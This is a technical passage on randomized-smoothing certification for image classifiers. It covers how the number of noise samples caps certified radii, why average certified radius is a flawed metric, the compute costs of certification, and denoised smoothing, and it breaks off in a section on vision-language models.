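The caps in the last section assume that f gives all n noisy copies the same label. On many images a few copies get a different label, and each one lowers the certified radius. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, one such copy reduces the lower confidence bound from 0.999931 to 0.999908 and the radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

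The table below gives the radius for several vote shares. The second column gives the theorem's radius if the vote share were exactly p_A. The certified radius would approach this value as the number of samples grows without limit.

| Share of votes for the label | Radius with unlimited samples | Radius with 100,000 samples | Radius with 1,000 samples | Loss from 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
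| 100% | no limit | 3.81σ | 2.46σ | 35% |
| 99.999% (1 dissenting vote in 100,000) | 4.26σ | 3.74σ | not possible | |
| 99.99% (10 in 100,000) | 3.72σ | 3.49σ | not possible | |
| 99.9% (100 in 100,000) | 3.09σ | 3.00σ | 2.36σ | 21% |
| 99% (1,000 in 100,000) | 2.33σ | 2.29σ | 1.98σ | 14% |
| 90% (10,000 in 100,000) | 1.28σ | 1.26σ | 1.11σ | 12% |

In a batch of 1,000 noisy copies, the share classified correctly can't be exactly 99.99%, since that would require 0.1 misclassified copies. For an image with a p_A of 0.9999, all 1,000 copies are classified correctly in about 90% of batches, so its certified radius is usually 2.46σ, a third less than the 3.72σ that the theorem gives for that p_A.

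### Estimation margin and cap

Part of the loss comes from ordinary sampling error. A valid lower bound has to lie some distance below the observed share p, and this distance, the estimation margin, is about

z·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 for α = 0.001. If 99% of 100,000 copies get the label, the margin is 0.00097 and the bound is about 0.989.

The margin formula breaks down when there are few dissenting votes. After a unanimous vote p is 1, so the formula gives a margin of zero and an infinite radius, while the exact Clopper-Pearson bound still allows for 6.9 errors per batch. When d copies dissent and d is a small share of n, the exact bound allows for about

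d + 3.09·√(d + 1) + 3.85

errors per batch. At d = 1,000, the square root term is 98 and the constant hardly matters. At d = 10, the exact bound allows for 24 errors and the margin formula for only 20.

Every image loses some radius to the estimation margin. The cap affects only images whose p_A is above α^(1/n), which is 0.9931 for 1,000 samples. With that many samples, an image with a p_A of 0.999 loses at least 0.63σ of its 3.09σ radius to the cap, even if every sample is assigned to the top class.

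### A formula for the average loss

In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) derived a simple formula for the average loss of radius over a test set, starting from the estimation margin and leaving out the cap.

With n ≥ 30 noisy copies, the share of votes for the top class can be treated as a draw from a normal distribution centred on p_A. The average lower bound is then about p_A − z·√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), and the average radius is about σ·Φ⁻¹ of that bound. The omitted term is reported to be at most 0.0006 when p_A is 0.95 and n is 1,000.

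Φ⁻¹ has no simple closed form, so they replace it with an approximation that Haim Shore published in 1982:

Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975.

This is accurate for moderate probabilities. At p = 0.99 it gives 2.34, and the true value is 2.33. But it never exceeds 5.06, while the true function has no upper limit.

Keeping only the terms proportional to 1/√n, they find that an image loses a fraction 0.135·h(p_A)·z/√n of its radius, where

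h(p) = (p^(−0.365)·(1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5·(1 − p)^(−0.365)) / (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135).

They take h to be almost constant, at about 12.14, when p_A is 0.8 or more. Since 0.135 × 12.14 is 1.64, every such image keeps about the same fraction of its radius, and so does the average:

average radius with n samples ≈ (1 − 1.64·z/√n) × average radius with unlimited samples.

The formula gives a radius loss of 1.6% at 100,000 samples, 5% at 10,000, 16% at 1,000 and 51% at 100. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 therefore shrinks the radius by about 15%. Seferis and colleagues say that using 10 or 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the radius by about 20%. By their formula, the reduction depends heavily on the starting point, and a hundredfold cut from 10,000 samples shrinks the radius by 48%.

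Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, restated the result with weaker assumptions and applied it to models that answer questions about images. The 2024 theorem assumes that p_A is spread evenly between some value β and 1, while the 2025 version requires only that nearly all images have a p_A above 0.7. The 2025 version also gives the ratio between the radii at any two budgets by dividing one budget's factor by the other's. It defines z as the two-sided value Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), or 3.29, which gives a predicted radius loss of 16% when the budget falls from 100,000 to 1,000 samples.

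The value of h is only roughly constant. Without Shore's approximation, the 1.64 becomes √(p(1 − p)) / (φ(Φ⁻¹(p))·Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. This expression equals 2.51 at p = 0.7, 1.70 at 0.8, 1.28 at 0.95 and 1.60 at 0.99, then rises to 3.04 at 0.999 and 6.79 at 0.9999.

The rise at the low end has little effect on the average, because images with a p_A near 0.5 have very small radii. With 1,000 samples, an image with a p_A of 0.6 loses about half its radius, but that is only 0.12σ. Radii are largest at the high end, so errors in the formula affect the average much more there.

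### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on seven classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had published, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They certified every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image at budgets from 25 to 10,000 samples, with α = 0.001. The table gives the average radius they measured at three of these budgets and the resulting losses.

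| Classifier | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 45% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
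| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |
| Formula | | | | 12% | 48% |

The formula gives roughly the right loss. For a cut to 100 samples, its prediction is close on CIFAR-10 and somewhat too low on ImageNet. For a cut to 1,000 samples, it underestimates the loss for all seven classifiers, and for the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 the true loss is more than twice the prediction. The smallest ImageNet loss, 18%, may be due to a misprint, because the average radius at σ = 0.5 rises by 28% between 500 and 1,000 samples, compared with 10% or 11% at the other two noise levels.

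Seferis and colleagues conclude that the results support the formula and that the loss does not depend on σ. They write that on ImageNet, cutting the number of samples from 100,000 to 100 reduces the average radius by "merely 50%", but in their own figures the loss is already 51% to 56% when the cut starts from 10,000. On CIFAR-10, however, the loss from 10,000 to 1,000 samples falls steadily as σ rises. We would expect this if the cap were responsible, because weaker noise leaves more images with a p_A close to 1.

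At very small budgets, the formula instead underestimates the radius. With 25 samples it predicts a radius of zero, but the classifiers kept 20% to 24% of the average radius they had with 10,000 samples.

### Images with p_A close to 1

For an image with a unanimous vote, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 reduces the certified radius by 35%, more than twice what the formula predicts. Both papers assume that p_A stays below some constant smaller than 1. Seferis and colleagues call this a technical requirement in their 2025 paper, because p_A is exactly 1 only if f gives the same label everywhere. But the formula becomes inaccurate well below 1, because the normal approximation needs a fair number of dissenting votes, and at p_A = 0.999 a batch of 1,000 copies has one on average.

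Published histograms suggest that such images are common. Seferis and colleagues estimated p_A from 100,000 samples for several classifiers and found that it was close to 1 for most images with each classifier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, found the same for an ImageNet classifier using a million samples per image. These results justify the assumption that p_A is mostly above 0.7, but they also mean that many images fall in the range where the formula fails.

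A histogram of p_A can't show how many images support a large radius, because 0.99 and 0.99999 are almost at the same point on its axis even though they support radii of 2.33σ and 4.26σ. Certified accuracy at a large multiple of σ is more informative. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 3σ requires that at most about 100 of them get a label other than the most common one. At σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images to 3σ with the correct label, about half of the 57% that the classifier labelled correctly. The corresponding figures were 12% and 44% at σ = 1. On CIFAR-10 they were 25% and 77% at σ = 0.25, and 8% and 66% at σ = 0.5.

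For some images, p_A is far closer to 1 than this. Chen and colleagues certified 29.8% of ImageNet images to a radius of 4σ at σ = 0.5, using up to 500,000 samples per image. These images have a p_A of at least 0.99997, and they make up more than half of those the classifier labelled correctly. If p_A were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, as the 2024 theorem allows, only 0.7% of images would have a radius of even 3σ.

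These images also contribute most of the average radius. In the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, 29% of images are certified to 3σ or more, which is a radius of at least 1.5. They add at least 0.44 to the classifier's average radius, which is 0.73 at 10,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, none of these images can be certified beyond 1.23, so each loses at least 18% of its radius.

Two years before the formula was published, Chen and colleagues reported figures that can be used to test it separately. As a baseline for their own method, they certified 500 images with the same reduced budget for each. They used classifiers trained with methods designed to enlarge the certified radius. The next table compares the measured loss in average certified radius with the formula's prediction and with the fall in the cap.

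| Classifier | Change in samples per image | Measured loss | Formula | Fall in the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 95,400 to 22,200 | 7.7% | 1.8% | 10% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 83,000 to 19,400 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 99,000 to 11,000 | 10.8% | 3.3% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91,400 to 14,800 | 6.9% | 2.5% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 70,400 to 14,800 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 11% |

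In every row, the measured loss is two to four times what the formula predicts but below the figure for the cap. This is consistent with some test images being at or near the cap and others well below it.

Chen and colleagues also report that, on ImageNet with σ = 1, the most radius any single image lost was 0.35 when the budget fell from 100,000 samples to 26,000, and 0.43 when it fell to 19,400. The cap falls by the same amounts, so the images that lose most are those with unanimous votes.

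These losses are modest in absolute terms. Certifying the 500 ImageNet images took 962 minutes with 100,000 samples per image and 213 minutes with 22,200, and the average radius at σ = 0.5 was still 0.752 with the smaller budget. A smaller budget can be reasonable for someone who mainly cares about the average radius, but it is a poor choice for someone who needs large radii.

Seferis and colleagues also suggest using the formula to decide whether to take more samples. After certifying an image with n samples, one could work out which p_A would give that radius, predict the radius at 100n samples, and stop early if the gain is too small. This works when there are enough dissenting votes to estimate p_A, but not after 1,000 unanimous votes. An image with a p_A of 0.9995 produces 1,000 unanimous votes 61% of the time and could never get a radius above 3.29σ, while an image with a p_A of 0.99999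 nearly always produces them and could get up to 4.26σ.

### Certified accuracy at other budgets

Seferis and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss of certified accuracy. To be certified at radius r with unlimited samples, an image needs a p_A above Φ(r/σ). With n samples, p_A must exceed this threshold by the estimation margin, which is at most z/(2√n) because √(p(1 − p)) never exceeds 1/2. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, at most a share z/√n of images fall within this margin above the threshold, which is 1 percentage point for 100,000 samples and 9.8 points for 1,000.

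At large radii the limit does not hold for real classifiers. With 100,000 samples, the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5. With 1,000 samples, the largest radius it can certify is 1.23, so its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 falls to zero.

In their 2025 paper, Seferis and colleagues make a weaker claim, applying the limit only to the average loss over all thresholds between 0.5 and 1, with each threshold weighted equally. Radii above 2.46σ, which 1,000 samples can never certify, correspond to thresholds above 0.9931. These thresholds receive only 1.4% of the weight, so the average can stay within the limit even when certified accuracy at large radii falls to zero.

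Without using a formula of this kind, Cohen and colleagues projected what certified accuracy their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 would have had if CERTIFY had used more or fewer samples, assuming that each label kept the same share of the votes. The projection uses each image's own votes, so it needs no assumption about how p_A is distributed. It also includes the cap, so the radius at which certified accuracy drops to zero falls from 0.95 with 100,000 samples to 0.62 with 1,000, and rises to 1.09 with a million.

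Assuming fixed vote shares is fairly safe for smaller budgets, because 100,000 votes already give a good estimate of what a smaller batch would contain. It is less reliable for larger budgets. An image with no dissenting votes in 100,000 would be projected to have none in 10 million, which would give it a radius of 4.83σ. But an image with a p_A of 0.99999 has a 37% chance of a unanimous vote on 100,000 copies, and its certified radius cannot exceed 4.26σ at any budget. The projected radius can also be too small. An image with a p_A of 0.999999 gets a dissenting vote in about one in ten batches of 100,000, and the projection would then give it about 4.2σ at 10 million samples, although the theorem supports 4.75σ.

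## How does the cap distort published robustness results?

Researchers usually publish certified accuracy at a list of radii, with one curve or table row for each noise level. Certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops straight to zero at the radius cap.

The table shows this for the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained and certified with the usual 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

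| Radius | σ = 0.12 (cap 0.46) | σ = 0.25 (cap 0.95) | σ = 0.5 (cap 1.91) | σ = 1 (cap 3.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 14% |

All eight zeros are at radii above the cap for their column. Every classifier would score zero there with 100,000 samples, so these entries don't measure how robust this classifier is. The column for σ = 0.12 is the most misleading, because the fall from 60% to zero makes the classifier look as if it resists only very small changes.

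Just below the cap, certified accuracy equals the share of test images that get the correct label in a unanimous vote, since a single dissenting vote lowers the radius. Certified accuracy falls from this share to zero at the cap, and the drop is larger for better training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of training CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. At σ = 0.5, an image needs at least 99,991 of 100,000 votes to reach a radius of 1.75. Gaussian training, which is ordinary training on noisy images, certified 4.8% of images at that radius, and the strongest method certified 23.0%. All seven methods certified no images at radius 2.

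The cliff also affects the choice of noise level, because it can make a larger σ look necessary when more samples would be enough. In the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues, every classifier with σ = 0.5 scores zero at radius 2, while those with σ = 1 score between 19.4% and 27.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 29.8% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5 by using more samples, which shows that the zeros come from the sampling budget. They tested only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the result doesn't prove that σ = 0.5 is better.

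### Checking published figures against the cap

A positive certified accuracy at a radius above the cap must be a mistake. One example is the 19% listed under σ = 0.5 in the ImageNet summary table of Cohen and colleagues. Two later papers confirm that it belongs to σ = 1. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) reports 0% for these classifiers at σ = 0.5 and 19% at σ = 1, and Sun and colleagues report 0% and 19.4%.

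The same check works for medians. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed two language models that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Each noisy copy requires running a model with 8 billion parameters, so Li used only 200 copies per input. This caps the certified radius at 1.826σ, or 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at the three noise levels tested.

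For one model on the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the median certified radii are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826. These medians equal the cap, so at least half of the certified inputs received a unanimous vote, and one could calculate the medians from n, α and σ without running the model. Li writes that median radii exceed the radius needed against the assumed attacker by a factor of 1.8 to 5. On HIKARI-2021 the needed radius is 0.25, so the factor of 1.8 at σ = 0.25 comes from the cap. With 100,000 samples, the factor could have been as high as 3.8.

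Li points out that certified accuracy drops sharply near 0.46 because 200 samples cap the radius there. The cap also makes the benefit of adding noise look larger than it is. For the other model on a second dataset, the median radius rises from 0.456 at σ = 0.25, which is at the cap, to 0.958 at σ = 1, which is only about half the cap for that noise level. More samples could raise the first figure much more than the second.

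### The case for a single number

The certified-accuracy curves of two classifiers often cross, so that neither is better at every radius. For example, Zhai and colleagues compared their training method, MACER, which maximizes the certified radius directly, with SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER had higher certified accuracy at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but lower at 0.75.

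They therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), which counts misclassified images as zero. MACER scored 0.556 and SmoothAdv 0.538. ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, because an image with certified radius R adds to the curve at every radius up to R. Using the whole curve avoids having to choose one radius in advance.

The cap cuts this area off on the right, so ACR can't exceed the smoothed classifier's accuracy multiplied by the cap. It also makes the ranking of classifiers depend on n. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues at σ = 1, MACER has an ACR of 0.760 and Consistency, which trains f to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an image, has 0.757. Consistency is more accurate at small radii and MACER at large ones. With 1,000 samples the cap is 2.46, and the area up to that radius is about 0.67 for Consistency and 0.66 for MACER,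 so the order reverses. This is a rough estimate because it ignores that using fewer samples also shrinks radii below the cap.

ACR has strongly influenced the field. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed general-purpose methods and certified them with CERTIFY. Of the 13 papers they found, 10 claimed the best results to date. Eight of those 10 reported ACR, and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

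### A constant classifier can have any ACR

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They first prove that a useless classifier can reach any ACR if it gets enough samples. Suppose that there are K classes and that f always returns the most common label in the test set. This label is correct for at least 1/K of the inputs. Every vote on those inputs is unanimous, so each gets a radius equal to the cap, and

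ACR ≥ σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))/K.

The cap grows without limit as n increases, so the ACR can exceed any target M. Solving for n shows that any n above ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ) is enough. (Sun and colleagues print this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds.)

On its own, the theorem matters little in practice when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 equally common classes, so at σ = 1 and 100,000 samples the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38. The best trained classifier in the comparison has 0.844, and matching that would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase the constant classifier's ACR, because its accuracy doesn't fall as the noise gets stronger. At σ = 2.5, with the usual 100,000 samples, its ACR is 0.95, higher than that of every trained classifier in the comparison. A classifier that Mohapatra and colleagues trained at σ = 3 had an average radius of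 0.32, while a constant classifier would have had 1.14.

With two classes, the constant classifier is competitive even at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier whose p_A is 0.9 on every input, using a balanced dataset, σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Samples per input | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
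| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as n grows. The second classifier labels every input correctly, while the constant one is wrong on half of them. With 1,400 samples, the constant classifier's ACR passes 1.28, the most the second can reach with any number of samples.

The last column assumes that the classifier wins exactly 90% of the votes every time. In practice the share varies, and a share above 90% adds more radius than an equally likely share below 90% removes. Averaging over this variation raises the classifier's ACR at 200 samples to about 0.916. The constant classifier then overtakes it at a slightly higher sample count, still below 250.

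### ACR rewards inputs that are already easy

Sun and colleagues also object that ACR gives most of its weight to inputs with a p_A close to 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the certified radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The first increase requires f to classify another 0.9% of noisy copies correctly, and the second another 76%.

This follows from the slope of Φ⁻¹, which is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 38 at 0.99, 297 at 0.999, and about 3,600 at 0.99993, the lower bound after 100,000 unanimous votes. An input with p_A below 0.5 has no certified radius, so raising its p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to ACR.

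The certified radius stops growing once all n noise samples vote for the same class, so n determines which improvements in p_A increase the reported radius. With 1,000 samples, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 0.4σ to the radius.

MACER shows how a training method can favour easy inputs. Its loss has one term for accuracy and one for the certified radius. The radius term applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly, and it stops rewarding radii beyond 4σ, just above the cap for 100,000 samples.

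Sun and colleagues looked for the same tendency in other methods. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training gave an accuracy of 68.7% on unaltered images and an ACR of 0.562. CAT-RS, which uses different losses for easy and hard inputs, gave 62.3% and 0.757. They also measured how strongly individual images influence the parameters of a finished model. The average influence of easy images (p_A above 0.5) was 0.45 times that of hard ones for Gaussian training and 4.28 times for CAT-RS. The other three methods they measured had ratios between 0.78 and 1.00, so only CAT-RS clearly gives easy images more influence than hard ones.

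They then tried to raise ACR by deliberately neglecting hard images. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low p_A, which removed 9% of the CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 0.25 and 42% at σ = 1. They also showed the model easy images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those images. The ACRs on CIFAR-10 were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a simpler version achieved 85% to 96% of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training.

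The new method clearly beats CAT-RS only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25 it ties CAT-RS, averaging 0.561 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. But the results still support the criticism of ACR, because a method designed to ignore hard inputs matched years of progress.

At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images with no other change barely changed accuracy, which went from 81.3% to 81.2%, while ACR rose from 0.486 to 0.515. At σ = 1, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%, while ACR rose from 0.534 to 0.665. The newer methods also certify far more images at large radii, which Sun and colleagues accept as real progress. Whether it is worth the lost accuracy depends on the application. Their example is a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some people's faces.

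### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When n and α are the same for every method, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. This removes most of the false zeros, because a classifier with a larger σ can still certify inputs at those radii. The best noise level still depends on n, as Chen and colleagues' result at radius 2 suggests.

For comparisons across budgets, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from about 100,000 samples per input. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for a smaller n or a different α without running the model again. In their example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires at least 81 of the 100 votes. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has a p_A of at least 0.81 on 31.6% of test images, so its expected certified accuracy is 31.6%,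 compared with 36.5% under the usual settings. No fixed conversion factor could replace this calculation because, as Seferis and colleagues note, the loss of certified accuracy at a given radius depends on the radius, the model and the dataset.

One classifier is better than another at every budget if, for every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it has more inputs above that value. In many pairs, such as the constant classifier and the one with a p_A of 0.9, neither classifier passes this test. The test then doesn't rank them, which is reasonable for that pair but doesn't help someone who has to choose between them.

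With 100,000 samples, the distribution also can't distinguish between values of p_A above about 0.99993, because images in that range often get unanimous votes and so have a measured share of exactly 1. The data therefore convert well to smaller sample budgets but less reliably to larger ones, as with the projections of Cohen and colleagues. Plotting Φ⁻¹(p_A) instead of p_A would make values close to 1 easier to tell apart.

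### What a fair comparison reports

A published certified accuracy or ACR is hard to interpret without n, α and σ. These determine the cap, so a reader who has them can tell which zeros in certified accuracy come from the sampling budget. Papers should also give the share of test inputs with unanimous votes. For these inputs the certified radius is the cap, and nobody can tell from the votes how much larger it would be with more samples. If the share is high, as in Li's results on HIKARI-2021, the average or median radius mostly reflects n and σ. Two classifiers with similar ACRs may then have quite different ACRs at a larger budget.

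The classifiers also need to be certified on the same images under the same settings. Zhai and colleagues report ACRs of 0.556, 0.726 and 0.792 for MACER on CIFAR-10 at the three noise levels, while Sun and colleagues report 0.529, 0.680 and 0.760 for the same method. These differences of 4% to 6% are larger than the new method's lead over CAT-RS at every noise level except σ = 1, where the two are about equal.

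## What do 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input mean for large models?

Certifying every classifier with the same large budget makes published results easier to compare, but it takes a lot of computing time. Each noisy copy of an input needs one forward pass, which is one run of the base classifier f. The time to certify one input is about

n × (time per pass) ÷ (number of passes that run in parallel).

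The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process many of them in one batch, and several GPUs can share the work. Adding GPUs shortens the wait but leaves the total GPU-hours the same.

### Running times for ordinary image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues certified images using 100,000 samples each on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a GPU from 2018. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer base classifier, or about 6,700 noisy copies per second. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, or about 900 noisy copies per second.

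At that speed, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours at one noise level. *RRISE* puts the time for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about two months on one GPU. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of these images, which takes about 15 hours. Sampling time also limits how many images researchers test, and a small test set makes the measured certified accuracy less precise.

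Larger budgets become impractical. With a million samples, one ImageNet image takes 18 minutes and the validation set takes 15,000 GPU-hours, while the radius cap rises only from 3.81σ at 100,000 samples to 4.35σ. Another tenfold increase would add about half a σ, and the validation set would take 17 years on one GPU.

Newer hardware does not always make certification faster. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that an RTX 3080, from the next generation of the same product line, takes about 5 seconds for 50,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and 200 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image take 400 seconds, almost four times as long as in 2019. The paper also puts the time for 1,000 ImageNet images at about a day, which implies 86 seconds per image instead of 200, but even that rate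 is slower than the 2019 result. Running times also depend on the network, the software and the batch size, so these comparisons are rough.

### Predictions without certificates

Predicting the smoothed classifier's label takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. With 100 samples per ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image and returned the correct label for 65% of images. It abstained on 12%, compared with 4% at 1,000 samples and 1% at 10,000.

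At α = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least 11 votes, all for the same label, before it can return a prediction. Its test is two-sided, and two equally likely labels would produce 10 unanimous votes about once in 500 tries, more often than the 1 in 1,000 that α allows.

A developer can therefore certify a test set once and then answer users with a few hundred samples each. The certified accuracy shows how often g is robust on inputs like those in the test set, but not whether it is robust on a particular user's input. A certificate for that input would be more useful, because if its radius is R, an attacker who altered the original image by less than R did not change the answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* argues that robots and autonomous vehicles need certificates at the point of use. Their small onboard processors often can't run large batches, so they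 process the noisy copies almost one at a time.

### When the model changes

A certificate depends on the votes of one particular model f. Fine-tuning f, or compressing it to run faster, can change how it labels noisy copies, so the old votes no longer give a valid bound on p_A and the developer has to certify every input again.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* mentions a method by Ugare and colleagues that speeds up certification after a developer modifies a trained model. A developer can reuse the original model's votes by bounding how often the two models disagree. If they give different labels to at most 1% of an input's noisy copies, the modified model's p_A is at most 0.01 lower than the original's.

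Suppose the old model gave the top label to 90,000 of 100,000 copies, and the new model agrees with it on all of 10,000 copies. Splitting α equally between the two bounds gives the new model a certified radius of 1.26σ. Certifying the new model directly with 10,000 copies would give 1.23σ if 90% of them got the label. For an input with unanimous votes, reuse gives 3.14σ, while certifying directly with 10,000 copies gives 3.20σ. Reuse therefore helps a little at moderate radii, but not near the cap.

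### Adding a denoiser

Developers usually train large models on clean images, so these models often mislabel noisy ones. Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which removes the noise with one network, called a denoiser, and then runs an unmodified classifier. The two networks together serve as f, so the theorem and the cap still apply, but every noisy copy must pass through both.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, starting from pure noise, so they learn to handle a wide range of noise levels. For a given σ, Carlini and colleagues scale the noisy image to match the step with the same amount of noise, then run the model once from there. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 71% of images, compared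 with 57% for the best earlier method.

The CIFAR-10 denoiser had 50 million parameters and the classifier had 87 million. Together they processed 825 noisy copies per second on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At that speed, 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes, eight times as long as the 2019 classifier needed on a weaker GPU. The full test set takes about 340 GPU-hours at one noise level.

For ImageNet, they used a denoiser with 552 million parameters, a classifier with 305 million and 10,000 samples per image. They report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 with a batch size of 32. The more plausible reading is that a whole batch takes 1.5 seconds, so the GPU processes about 21 noisy copies per second and certifies one image in about eight minutes. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, certifying one image would take over four hours, and their 1,000 test images would take about 4,200 GPU-hours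 at each noise level.

The smaller budget lowers the cap to 3.20σ, which may explain part of a weakness at large radii. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of ImageNet images. They describe this as 7 percentage points below the best result, but their own table lists a method with 23.4%, a gap of about 10 points. They suggest that the denoiser invents details that belong to another class when the noise is strong. But certifying a radius of 3 at σ = 1 also requires a larger share of the votes when there are fewer samples, at least 9,997 of 10,000 compared with about 99,900 of the usual 100,000. An image with a p_A of 0.9995 is almost always certified at this radius with 100,000 samples, but fails about three times in four with 10,000. Certifying the same images with 100,000 samples would show how much of the gap is due to the budget, but it would take ten times as much compute.

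Carlini and colleagues run the denoiser only once per noisy copy, although image generators normally use hundreds of steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the computation needed for the full process grows in proportion to the number of steps. The full process also adds fresh noise at every step, which removes information about the original image, and Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers classified the resulting images less accurately.

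A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better but needed 35 denoiser runs per copy. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0% and a weaker one's from 35.8% to 53.8%. If denoising uses nearly all the computing time, a developer with a fixed time limit could draw only about 2,900 samples instead of 100,000, which lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 2.82σ. The extra runs help images whose p_A is low, but they reduce the certified radius of images already near the cap.

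In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use 20 denoising steps and steer them towards the original image. They prove that the usual radius formula still holds as long as the total information taken from the image stays within a fixed limit. With 10,000 samples, each image takes 200,000 denoiser runs. They tested 250 ImageNet images, so a single image changes the result by 0.4 percentage points.

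Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested a version of their method that takes a majority vote over five denoised results for each noisy copy. At σ = 2, it certified 32.0% of images at radius 0, compared with 26.8% for the single-step method of Carlini and colleagues. At σ = 1, the single-step method was slightly better, with 62.0% against 60.4%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report that without the votes, their advantage at strong noise shrinks at larger radii.

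### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers a prompt about an image in free text, so it has no fixed set of labels, and two answers that mean the same thing can use different words. Treating each distinct text as its own label would split the votes among so many labels that hardly any input could be certified.

In their 2025 paper, Seferis and colleagues solve this with a second model, the judging model, which sorts the answers into classes. They describe three ways to do this:

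- The judging model labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, each command is a class, and the judging model only corrects typing errors.
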